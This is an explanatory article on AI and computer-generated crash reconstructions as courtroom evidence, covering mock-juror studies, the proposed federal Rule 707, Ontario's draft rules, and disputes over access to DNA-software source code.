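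The participants understood the difference between illustrative and substantive evidence. According to JD Supra's *Visualize Damages*, they thought the images were more accurate when the researchers called them substantive. But the label made no significant difference to the awards in two of the three experiments, or when the researchers combined all three. Park and Feigenson concluded that "whether demonstratives are used at all" seemed to matter most. In *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors’ Legal Judgments*, Park and Lee (2020) similarly found that visual evidence made people more likely to hold a defendant liable, even though they could tell illustrative from substantive evidence.

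The images worked by convincing people that the man's impairment was severe, which is a proper reason to award more, and emotion played no significant part. The results therefore don't prove that the images had too much influence. But they suggest that calling a film illustrative won't reliably make jurors give it less weight, and American courts admit animations on easier terms partly because they assume the label has that effect.

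The hindsight experiments are discouraging too. Roese and his colleagues told the students who had seen the accident to disregard it, but the students couldn't.

A more specific instruction might work better. The judge could tell jurors that the car stopped in 65 of the expert's 100 runs, that the film shows one of those 65, and that the result depends on a reaction time nobody measured. Jurors would then have a number to use, rather than only a general warning like the one in *Serge*. Nobody appears to have tested either this instruction or the limiting instruction suggested with draft Rule 707.

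### Alternatives and opposing films

Another approach is to ask jurors to think of other explanations. Roese and Vohs conclude that this can reduce hindsight bias, but Norris says that such efforts have had only a minimal effect. A judge could still easily try it, for example by asking jurors before they watch the film to consider how else the collision might have happened. It probably works best when the alternatives are specific, such as a driver who was looking in the mirror.

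Norris also quotes a proposal by Michael Dilich, a reconstructionist who co-wrote the propensity study, and two colleagues. They call the usual accident diagram a "hindsight diagram" because it directs attention to the outcome and to what the driver should have done. They would add a "foresight diagram" of what the driver knew and did not know when the danger first appeared. A film could do the same by showing only what was visible from the driver's seat, but if it stopped just before the impact, the propensity effect might undo the benefit.

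The opponent can also respond with a film of their own. Bennett and colleagues mention *People v. Hood* (1997), in which a California court admitted simulations from both the prosecution and the defence. An opposing film makes an alternative vivid, which cross-examination may not do. In the Indiana experiment only the injured girl's side had films, and in the murder experiment only the defendant's side did, so neither tested whether a rival film would cancel the effect.

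Opposing films could also mislead jurors in a new way. Suppose the slower car stops in 95 runs out of 100. The claimant shows one of the 95 and the defendant shows one of the other five. Each film accurately shows a run of the model, but jurors who see one of each may well conclude that the chances are about even. For the response to be fair, jurors would also need to know how often each result occurred. This remedy also works only if the other side can afford a film.

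### Plainer pictures

The black-and-white film, in which the model of car made no difference, is modest evidence that plain graphics remove some irrelevant influences. Showing cars as grey boxes would also stop a generative model from adding details no witness described, such as a wet road or a glance, and would remind jurors that they are not watching a recording.

But an inaccurate animation can still mislead people when its graphics are plain. The animation of the fall from the building was made in the 1990s, yet it persuaded people that someone who slipped could land 25 feet away. The animations that doubled hindsight bias showed vehicles from above and were also far from photorealistic. Movement seems to be enough to mislead people, so a judge who orders simpler pictures still has to check that the physics is right.

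### Trial by judge alone

Judges may be less likely than jurors to give a film too much weight. They see many experts, know the difference between an animation and a simulation, and in many courts have to give written reasons that an appeal court can examine. In the Manchester case, the judge went through both experts' assumptions and explained which he rejected.

However, training doesn't make people immune to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs list studies that found it in medical diagnosis and auditing, and say that experienced decision-makers often confuse the bias with learning from experience. The experiments on animation described here used mostly students, so they provide no direct comparison with judges. A judge sitting alone also has to watch a film to decide whether to exclude it. If he excludes it, he then has to decide the case as if he had not seen it.

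Written reasons may be a weaker safeguard than they appear. In a later phase of *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, participants learned how a legal rule would convert their percentages of fault into compensation. They rarely changed their findings, but those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule. A judge persuaded by a film might likewise sincerely attribute the decision to other evidence, such as skid marks.

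### Showing more than one outcome

The most direct remedy is to show jurors several runs instead of one. In the worked example, an expert could show 20 small films on one screen. The slower car would stop in time in 13 and hit the pedestrian in the other 7.

The method works only if the expert doesn't choose the runs. In the Indiana experiment, the expert showed the truck at 40 and 45 mph. The truck missed the girl's car at both speeds, so the extra films made his case look stronger without showing any uncertainty. Bennett and colleagues also cite *Pino v. Gauthier* (1993), in which a Louisiana appeals court upheld a decision to keep out a specially made tape "containing only favorable outcomes". To avoid this, the program could draw the runs at random from all those that fit the evidence, and the expert could give the other side the complete set.

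None of the experiments above tested such a display, so it is unclear how jurors would react. They might remember the seven collisions better than the 13 safe stops, because collisions are more dramatic. They might also ignore the proportions and conclude that the expert doesn't know what would have happened.

The worked example supplies a benchmark for a fairly simple test, because the film of the middle run is the same whether the slower car stops in 65 per cent of runs or in 97. Researchers could give half the mock jurors the evidence for 65 per cent and the other half the evidence for 97. Within each half, some would see the single film and the rest all twenty. Jurors who weigh the evidence properly should be much surer in the 97 per cent case that the slower car would have stopped. If those who saw the single film were equally sure in both cases, the film would have hidden the uncertainty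 from them, and researchers could check whether jurors who saw all twenty films recognised it.

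## Does AI output need an evidence rule of its own?

An engineer who shows jurors a film has to answer questions about where it came from, but a film can also reach court without an engineer. Suppose a claims adjuster uploads dashcam footage to an online service, enters a speed of 30 mph, and downloads a lifelike film in which the slower car stops before reaching the pedestrian. The adjuster can truthfully testify to these steps while knowing nothing about how the service works.

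US federal law has no clear test for that film. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so if an engineer had relied on the service, the judge would have had to examine its reliability. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party introduces AI output through a lay witness who merely "pressed the button", or under Rule 902(13), which lets a party authenticate a computer's output with a written certificate.

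Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence. The committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The opponent may still object that the adjuster's film is unreliable, even if it comes with a certificate. But no rule clearly makes the adjuster's side prove its reliability, and authentication requires less than that.

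### The first version of Rule 707

The committee agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule for such evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gives the example of software that reaches conclusions about DNA samples. The committee was reluctant to put the new rule in Rule 702, the obvious place for it, because it had amended Rule 702 only in 2023 and thought a subdivision about machines would be too specific for a rule that covers every kind of expert.

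The committee drafted a separate rule, Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that members voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the Rule 702 standards if Rule 702 would apply to the same testimony from a witness. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

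This rule would have applied to the adjuster's film, because it normally takes an expert to say what a car would have done at another speed. The judge would have had to find the service's method reliable before jurors saw the film.

The committee had not decided whether it wanted a rule when it published this one for comment in August 2025. Furman explains that members hoped the comments would help them decide whether any rule was necessary.

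### What the commenters said

Of the 59 comments on the proposed rule on AI evidence that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, three supported it as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. By comparison, 14 of the 15 comments on a proposal about using past convictions to discredit witnesses strongly supported it. The lawyers who testified at a hearing in January were also sceptical of the AI rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

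Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover emails, faxes and data copied from a phone. They also found the exemption for simple scientific instruments vague. In a crash case, for example, a car's event data recorder measures speed, like an instrument, but it also determines when to save the data, and few lawyers could say whether it is simple.

Other commenters objected to borrowing the standards of Rule 702, which the committee's predecessors wrote for human experts. One, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), argued that the new rule should be "custom-made for its purpose". Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules as the committee's Reporter, replied that parties often present AI output through an expert, whose testimony would face two different standards if the new rule set its own.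 That seems a good reason to keep the standards the same. Otherwise, two films from the same crash-reconstruction program could face different tests because an engineer testified about only one of them.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, objected that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. Its comment, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), calls the aim laudable but urges the committee to reject the text. Other commenters worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would give parties a recognised way to do without one.

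Whether that worry is justified depends on what judges do now. If they already refuse to admit a program's conclusions without an expert, Rule 707 might encourage some of them to start admitting them. If they admit such conclusions once a party has authenticated them, the rule would raise the standard. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee on the rule from the beginning, told it in May 2026 that a judge today could admit software's analysis of a phone through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, which she considered untenable. Nobody seems to have counted how often judges do this.

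The Justice Department thinks the problem has yet to appear in court. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the department would rather have no Rule 707. She argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. She also argued that many common technologies combine AI with something else, so courts would struggle to tell which ones the rule covered.

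The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed. They told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders are seeing this too. She suggested that the need for an expert depends on whether a program copies data or draws inferences from it. A program called Cellebrite can make an exact copy of a phone's contents, and that may not require an expert. But if someone then feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers who knows whom, the tool is doing an expert's work.

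Under a new rule, prosecutors, who offer much of this evidence, would have to find the experts, and defense lawyers would gain a new ground for excluding it. The distinction between copying a phone and inferring who knows whom also applies to crashes. Reading a car's speed from its recorder is copying, while working out what the car would have done at another speed is inference. But so far the examples in the committee's report concern facial recognition, phones and the comparison of artworks. The Justice Department is probably right that the problem is still hypothetical for crash reconstructions, because someone with a serious injury claim nearly always hires an engineer.

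### The redraft

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707, but it kept working on a revised text. The Reporter had prepared three versions, which differ on when the proponent needs an expert.

| Version | To persuade the judge | In front of the jury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Expert required | Expert not required |
| Two | Expert ordinarily required, other proof in exceptional circumstances | Expert not required |
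| Three | Expert required | Expert required |

Version Three would hardly be a new rule, because it would always require an expert, and Rule 702 already governs expert testimony. Members preferred Version Two. Some commenters had told them that good validation tests could establish reliability without an expert, and that a fixed requirement might become outdated as the technology improved.

Version Two copies the four requirements of Rule 702 into the new rule instead of referring to them. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond. Roth suggested letting judges excuse late notice for good cause, since a defendant may not know before trial whether such evidence will be needed.

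The redraft replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts of which a court may take judicial notice, meaning facts so reliably established that no one has to prove them. The Reporter gave the example of distances from Google Maps. Shapiro thought judicial notice was too subjective to protect accepted technologies. Roth expected courts to take some time to agree on which technologies qualified.

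The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", a term it takes from a 2020 statute. The term covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A learned model of a driver seems to fit. It is less clear whether a conventional crash program does, because although it predicts where the cars will go, the statute also describes AI systems as perceiving environments and automatically turning what they perceive into models. The draft note would have judges consider that passage too, and a physics program does not perceive an environment when an engineer types in the speeds and friction values.

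A judge who adopted the narrower reading would apply Rule 707 to a film from a learned model but not to one from a physics program. A physics film offered without an expert would then fall back into the gap that the 2025 version would have closed. This may do little harm, because physics programs are on the whole better tested than learned models. But a physics program's answer can depend just as heavily on a guessed reaction time, and jurors need that guess explained whichever program made the film.

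### A crash film with an expert and without one

The redraft would change almost nothing for a film that comes with an expert. It covers only evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. An engineer who uses a learned model to predict when a driver would have braked must already satisfy the same four requirements under Rule 702. In *Jensen*, the Utah cyclist case, the judge would have had the same questions for the reconstructionist and the same grounds for admitting his simulations. The opponent would gain mainly from the draft note, since a judge applying Rule 702 might borrow its list of things to check.

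A reconstructionist may know a great deal about tyres but nothing about the learned model that supplied the driver's reactions in his film. Because the film comes with an expert witness, the redraft, read literally, would not apply, and neither would its requirement for an expert who can "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". Rule 702 has no such express requirement, so a party might do better with an expert in the wrong field than with no expert.

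A careful judge can prevent this. Under the draft note, judges would use Rule 702 to scrutinise an expert's reliance on AI, and the Washington judge in *Puloka* did much the same when the defence's video expert could not explain how the AI had been trained. But this works only if the judge notices that the expert's expertise doesn't match the model. Writing the requirement into whichever rule governs experts who use AI would be safer, because reconstructionists are far more common in crash cases than adjusters with online services.

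The redraft was written for cases like the adjuster's film. Before trial, the judge would decide whether the proponent had shown that the film is reliable, which would ordinarily require an expert. The alternative in the draft note is "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

That alternative should rarely be enough for a counterfactual film, because a low overall error rate can hide a much higher one in close cases like those that reach a court. For example, if the online service was right about 980 of 1,000 staged emergency stops, all 20 of its mistakes might have been among the 100 close ones.

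Even perfect test results would not establish that the adjuster had applied the service reliably to this case. They can show that it computes stopping distances well, but not that the adjuster should have entered 30 mph instead of 20, or that this pedestrian would have kept walking. Somebody has to justify the changed condition and what the film holds fixed. A factual output, such as a speed that software estimates from video, involves fewer such choices, so the exception makes more sense there.

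The redraft also leaves open whether the expert must testify before the jury. Roth pointed out that a proponent must "provide" an expert, and assumed that the committee chose the word so that the expert need not always testify. An engineer might satisfy the judge with a written statement, and the adjuster could then play the film to jurors without a witness who understood it. The opponent could call its own expert. It could also attack the film much as lawyers attack a witness, by showing that the program produced inconsistent results, such as other runs of the simulation in which the car did not stop.

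The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recognised the problem at its November 2025 meeting, when it tentatively agreed to recommend a jury instruction (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). In the later draft note, the committee suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The experiments with labelled images give little reason to think a general warning like this would help much. Version Three would be better for counterfactual films. Critics could fairly complain that it adds little to Rule 702, but it ensures that someone has to defend the reaction time in front of the jury.

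### Where the project stands

In June 2026 the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, sent back Rule 707 for further study, along with draft Rule 901(c), a separate proposal on suspected deepfakes. The drafters had decided to consult two panels of outside experts at their autumn meeting, one of AI specialists and one of civil and criminal lawyers. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists the meeting for 15 October in Boston.

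The experts' first task was to help decide whether either rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Members also wanted advice on how to define AI and how a party might prove that an AI's conclusions are reliable. The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 since then, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The article attributes the trouble to worries about the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and the fact that rulemaking moves more slowly than the technology.

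The slow pace of rulemaking is a handicap here. A rule published for comment in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, and the committee's decision to wait adds at least another year. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years away, and suggested that the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. By 2029, both the online service in the example and the meaning of "artificial intelligence" may be very different.

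U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) announces the proposed amendments to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 that the judiciary published in August 2026. The Rule 104 amendment would not settle whether a lay witness's film has to be reliable. It would require proponents to prove preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence unless another rule provides otherwise, as Rule 901 does for authentication.

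A federal rule would not bind state courts, which hear most American lawsuits over road accidents. Any influence there would come from states copying it, as many model their evidence rules on the federal ones. The states have not agreed on a solution of their own, according to Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. For now, a state or federal judge who sees the adjuster's film has to apply the ordinary rules.

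### Treating AI output as hearsay

Bellin's own solution is to treat what an AI system "told" a witness as hearsay. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his article, forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*. Bellin thinks the existing rules work well for experts who use AI and for forgeries. Like the committee, he sees a gap in the rules for witnesses who are not experts. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out.

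Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Under the federal definition, only a person can make such a statement. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude AI output by default but could admit some of it under the exceptions to the hearsay rule. He considers those exceptions surprisingly well suited to the task.

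On this approach, the adjuster's film counts as the program's assertion that the car would have stopped, so the judge would exclude it unless a hearsay exception applied. Many exceptions, such as the one for remarks made in the shock of an event, depend on human psychology and wouldn't fit a program. The exception for routine business records fits poorly because the film was made for a lawsuit. That leaves the residual exception in Rule 807, for hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply it, the judge would have to ask how well the service had been tested and whether the inputs were sound, much as under Rule 707.

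The proposal's main attraction is that a judge who knew nothing about AI would keep the film out unless the proponent gave a good reason to admit it. The committee's objection that nobody can cross-examine a program carries less weight here than it first seems to, because a party whose program output is excluded can call an engineer who has tested the program, just as a party can call a neighbour whose remark is excluded. The redraft aims to bring about this kind of testimony.

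The proposal could, however, have a larger effect on films presented with an expert. Rule 703 lets experts rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, but it strictly limits how much of it they may disclose to jurors. If a simulation's output became hearsay, an engineer might be allowed to testify that the slower car would have stopped, but not to play the film. Some judges might welcome that, because animations can mislead. But it would disrupt the long-standing practice of admitting simulations as substantive evidence once they pass the reliability test, and Bellin believes the rules for experts already work. Anyone drafting the change would need to exempt output that an expert has shown to be reliable.

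A rule about "statements by artificial intelligence" would also still have to define AI and settle whether a conventional crash program counts, a question that troubled those who commented on the federal proposal, Rule 707. Bellin's abstract says that proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the published text, although the redraft remains under study.

### Ontario's draft rules

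Ontario's draft civil rules focus on disclosure. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal chairs the committee that wrote them. After consulting lawyers in 2025, the committee heavily amended the rules and submitted them to the Attorney General. Lauwers expected the revised text in November 2026.

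When a party acknowledges that evidence is AI-generated, a court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to support its validity and reliability. The rules give priority to two kinds of bias: discrimination of the sort prohibited by Ontario's Human Rights Code, and unrepresentative samples. Unrepresentative samples could easily matter in a crash case, for instance if a model learned how people brake from recordings made mostly in dry weather. If a court finds that a party offered AI-generated material without disclosing its origin, the material is presumptively inadmissible.

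As Wilbur describes them, these powers don't depend on whether an expert offers the evidence, so they would apply to the ordinary crash film, which the American redraft hardly touches. An engineer who used a learned driver model might have to name it and give its training data, and the other side would not first have to dispute whether he was the right kind of expert. An expert who didn't know the training data would have a problem in Ontario, even if he knew a great deal about tyres.

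Prompts were the difficult part of the draft. Lauwers points out that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with colleagues' can produce a materially different answer from asking about the worker's lack of productivity. But prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy and are arguably privileged. The draft therefore gives the other side no automatic right to see them, but if a party keeps its prompts private, the judge may refuse to admit the evidence.

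This is a sensible compromise for reconstructions, because a prompt can determine the result. If someone asks a video generator for a car that brakes and stops safely in front of a pedestrian, the film will probably show a safe stop whatever the real distances were. The court could not properly weigh such a film without seeing the prompt, and a party that wants to keep its strategy private can choose not to offer the film as evidence.

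A prompt doesn't reveal how many other films the party made and discarded. A wider reform of Ontario's civil procedure may affect whether the opponent finds out. Under a proposal from December 2025, parties would no longer have to produce all relevant documents, only those they rely on and those they know the other side would need. Films in which the slower car hit the pedestrian seem to belong in the second group, but the party that made them would be the first to decide whether they do. The same reform would limit oral questioning before trial to about three hours in most cases, which leaves little time to find out how a party chose one film from several hundred.

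## Who can check the model behind a reconstruction?

Suppose the other side's engineer receives only the film of the slower car and a short report on the method. She can time the car between two lamp posts, work out how hard it brakes, and object if no real car could brake like that. But she would have to run the model herself to find out what would have happened if the simulated driver had reacted a fifth of a second later, which in the earlier worked example is enough to make the slower car hit the pedestrian.

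### What a check needs

| What the engineer needs | What she can find out from it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs, such as distances, speeds and friction | Which values came from measurements and which are guesses |
| The model's name and exact version | Whether the published tests used the same program |
| Settings | How attentive the simulated driver is, and how many options he considers before acting |
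| Prompts | Whether somebody asked for the result that the film shows |
| Random seeds | Whether these inputs really produce this film |
| Discarded runs | How often the slower car failed to stop |
| A description of the training data | Whether the model learned from similar roads, weather and drivers |
| Validation reports | How large the errors were in comparable crashes |
| A working copy of the model | What happens under other assumptions |

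Discarded runs matter more here than with most computer evidence. Suppose the slower car stops in one run out of ten. An expert who makes 20 runs has an 88 per cent chance of at least one in which it stops, and can then make an accurate film of that run. The US federal rules of civil procedure do not clearly settle whether he must hand over the other runs. His report has to include the facts or data he considered, which seems to cover those runs, but the rules also protect drafts of the report, and a lawyer might call a discarded film a draft.

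A validation report can also be unreliable if the developer trained and tested the model on the same staged collisions. The model may have memorised the outcomes, so a good score is no evidence of how well it would reconstruct a new crash.

The May 2026 draft note to Rule 707, the proposed federal rule on AI evidence, has its own list of checks. As Furman sets it out, a judge would usually consider:

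- whether the inputs are good enough to make the output valid, including whether the training data represents the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through "meaningfully available research licenses";
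- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose.

This is a good list, though it was plainly not written for counterfactuals. It leaves out the changed condition, the facts held fixed and the runs that were not shown. The fourth item is probably the most useful for a crash film, because an engineer with access to the model can examine most of the others herself.

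The note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this with an expert who explains the training and with studies that show a low error rate. Proponents of evidence from learned models may usually have to rely on this exception. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), a comment from an association of claimants' lawyers, points out that even the developers of such systems often can't explain exactly how they work.

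Lawyers also worry about when they would get this information. In *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), Robert Friedman of the law firm King & Spalding told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that he expected parties to fight over logs, settings and trade secrets in the last weeks before trial unless they had a duty to disclose early. Another lawyer, Mark Abramowitz, noted that many companies' products run on ChatGPT and asked whether its maker, OpenAI, would have to hand over its training materials or code. A crash-film service built on another company's model would raise the same difficulty, since the service may not have the records the engineer needs.

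### The DNA software cases

Courts have said little about how much access to the model the opponent of a crash simulation should get, but they have argued for years about software that interprets DNA. When several people have touched a gun, their DNA mixes, and an analyst may be unable to separate it. Programs such as TrueAllele compare the probability of the mixture if the suspect contributed to it with its probability if a random person did instead. Defendants have asked to see the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote.

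*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, is the leading decision in favor of disclosure. Prosecutors accused Pickett of taking part in a Jersey City shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered to let his expert look at the code if a company representative supervised and a camera recorded the review. The expert could take notes only by hand, and a breach would carry an automatic $1 million fine.

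The appeal judges held that Pickett was entitled to the code, with its bug reports and change logs, under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. They accepted that the code was a trade secret, but reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information, not to keep relevant information from someone on trial. A defendant must first show a particular need. The judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company; and anything else unique to the case. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, the judges wanted a protective order with "teeth" and mentioned professional discipline and criminal contempt.

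A year later, New York's highest court refused disclosure of the same program's code. TrueAllele had linked John Wakefield to the amplifier cord used to strangle a man. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that about 25 validation studies, four of them by independent laboratories, had helped establish general acceptance of the method, even though no one outside the company had read the code. Judge Rivera agreed to uphold the conviction, but only because the other evidence was overwhelming. She thought the trial judge should not have admitted the results while the code was secret and the developer had been involved in so many of the studies.

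The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Pickett supported his request with a detailed statement from an engineer who had reviewed similar programs. Wakefield called no expert at the hearing, and when the prosecution refused his demand for the code, he never filed a motion showing why he needed it. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes it as an open question whether a New York defendant could get the code under a protective order. A party who wants the model behind a crash film would do well to follow Pickett's example and have an engineer explain which disputed point access would help settle.

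A federal appeals court sided with New York in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) held that the defence in a gun case did not need TrueAllele's source code, because "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device." But the defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, the results of other programs, and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. An engineer who got the equivalent for a crash model would have most of what the table above lists. A court that cites *Anderson* as a reason to refuse the code should ask whether the opponent has had a similar chance to test the program.

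Access also does little good unless somebody has the time to use it. In March 2025, the trial judge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* admitted results from a rival program, STRmix, after twelve days of testimony and argument (Lemieux, 2025). The defence's computer scientists had said that a comprehensive review of the software was essential, but the judge observed that none of them had completed one.

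### Reading the code or testing the program

Reading the code can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. New York City's medical examiner used the program FST in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code, reviewers found it did not follow the method its makers had described. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court in *Pickett* that FST contained a secret function that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. They also reported that a coding fault in another program, STRmix, had affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new figures. STRmix's developers (2021) replied that the court had received some incorrect information about their software.

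Heimdahl and Matthews also argued that correct results on the samples in a validation study don't rule out errors on other samples. The same is true of crash programs. A program that mistakenly treated downhill slopes as uphill would pass every test on a level track, but would show the slower car stopping too soon on a downhill slope. Someone reading the code might quickly notice the wrong sign.

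Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, thinks its TrueAllele software can be checked by testing alone, without reading the code. He estimated that the program has 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. This objection to reading the code is weaker now that AI tools can search code of this length for faults much faster, although a person would still have to confirm what they found.

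In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, Perlin describes running five other programs on the data from the *Anderson* gun. All five connected the gun to Anderson. Their results ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference, though Bove called them similar to TrueAllele's figure of 11.5 trillion. Perlin explains that the two most powerful programs gave figures in the trillions.

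This kind of agreement would be less reassuring in a reconstruction of a braking car. All of those figures point to the same suspect, but if the results of two crash programs differ by three metres, one may show the car hitting someone and the other may show it missing them. Running a second program is still an inexpensive and useful check, but it can't test a guessed reaction time that both programs use.

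The code is much less informative when the model is learned. It describes how to train and run the network, but the simulated driver's behaviour depends on the numbers the network learned, often millions of them, which nobody can read as instructions. An engineer learns more by changing one detail of the simulated scene at a time. If the simulated driver brakes later when the pedestrian wears a brighter coat, or reacts differently when the car is red, the model has a fault, even if the engineer can't identify it.

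Neither method will catch the error when someone gives a sound program the wrong facts. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* describes a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence partly because the government had not given the laboratory facts it needed. The testing was unusually complex because six biological relatives had used the comforter in question. In a crash case, an expert might similarly run a well-tested program without knowing that a parked van had blocked the driver's view.

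For most crash films, being able to rerun the model is probably more useful than seeing its code. The code becomes important when a rerun gives a result that nobody can explain, or when the vendor's terms prevent proper testing.

### When the vendor has changed the model

An engineer can only rerun a model that still exists. Perlin testified in *Wakefield* that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions since 1999 and that his team "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones. In *Pickett*, the technology organisation Upturn pointed out that the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited.

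An update that the developer might describe as a minor improvement can change the outcome of a case. In the worked example, suppose a new version changed only the simulated drivers' median reaction time, raising it from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds. The slower car's chance of stopping would fall from 65 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the claimant would lose instead of winning.

Companies that offer AI models online often retire them within a year or two, while a serious injury claim can easily take longer to reach trial. Some services also adapt to their users. William Carlucci, a lawyer who testified to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, warned that AI tools can take a user's past inputs into account, so the opponent might get a different result from the same tool on the same day.

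A federal judge can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records it needed for a lawsuit. But the vendor is usually not a party, and the expert may never have had a copy of the model to preserve. If the old version is gone, running the new one gives only indirect evidence about the original result. A matching result is mildly reassuring, but if the results differ, nobody can tell whether the developer fixed an error or introduced one.

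An expert can reduce the problem by using a program that runs on his own computer and keeping that copy. With an online model, he can save several thousand runs at the start, covering the plausible range of speeds, distances and reaction times. The other side could then look up the results for most of the assumptions it might want to try, but it couldn't test anything the expert had not thought to vary.

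### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts in England have wrongly convicted people on the output of a program that the defendants could not check. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls in branch accounts where no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, most of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. She didn't get the records she needed, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others by statute in 2024.

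English law made such cases harder to defend. A 1984 statute required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In cases like Misra's, that evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office.

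The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025 and took responses until April. It distinguished evidence that software generates from digital material such as text messages and photographs. This distinction is sensible because a fault in a program that calculates something can be very hard to see in the result.

The presumption would not prove much about a counterfactual film. A crash program can work as intended and still give the wrong answer because the real driver reacted more slowly than the simulated one. An English judge could presume that the computer calculated correctly and still require the expert to justify the reaction time, the friction and the choice of what to change. But a court might wrongly treat a presumption about the machine as a reason to trust the whole reconstruction.

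### Who holds the crash data

An opponent with a working copy of the model still needs the crash data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible in August 2025 for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had bent down to look for his phone. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the compensation plus punitive damages came to about $243 million.

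The claimants had spent years trying to get the data that the car recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data. The claimants' experts then recovered it from the car's computer, along with signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose.

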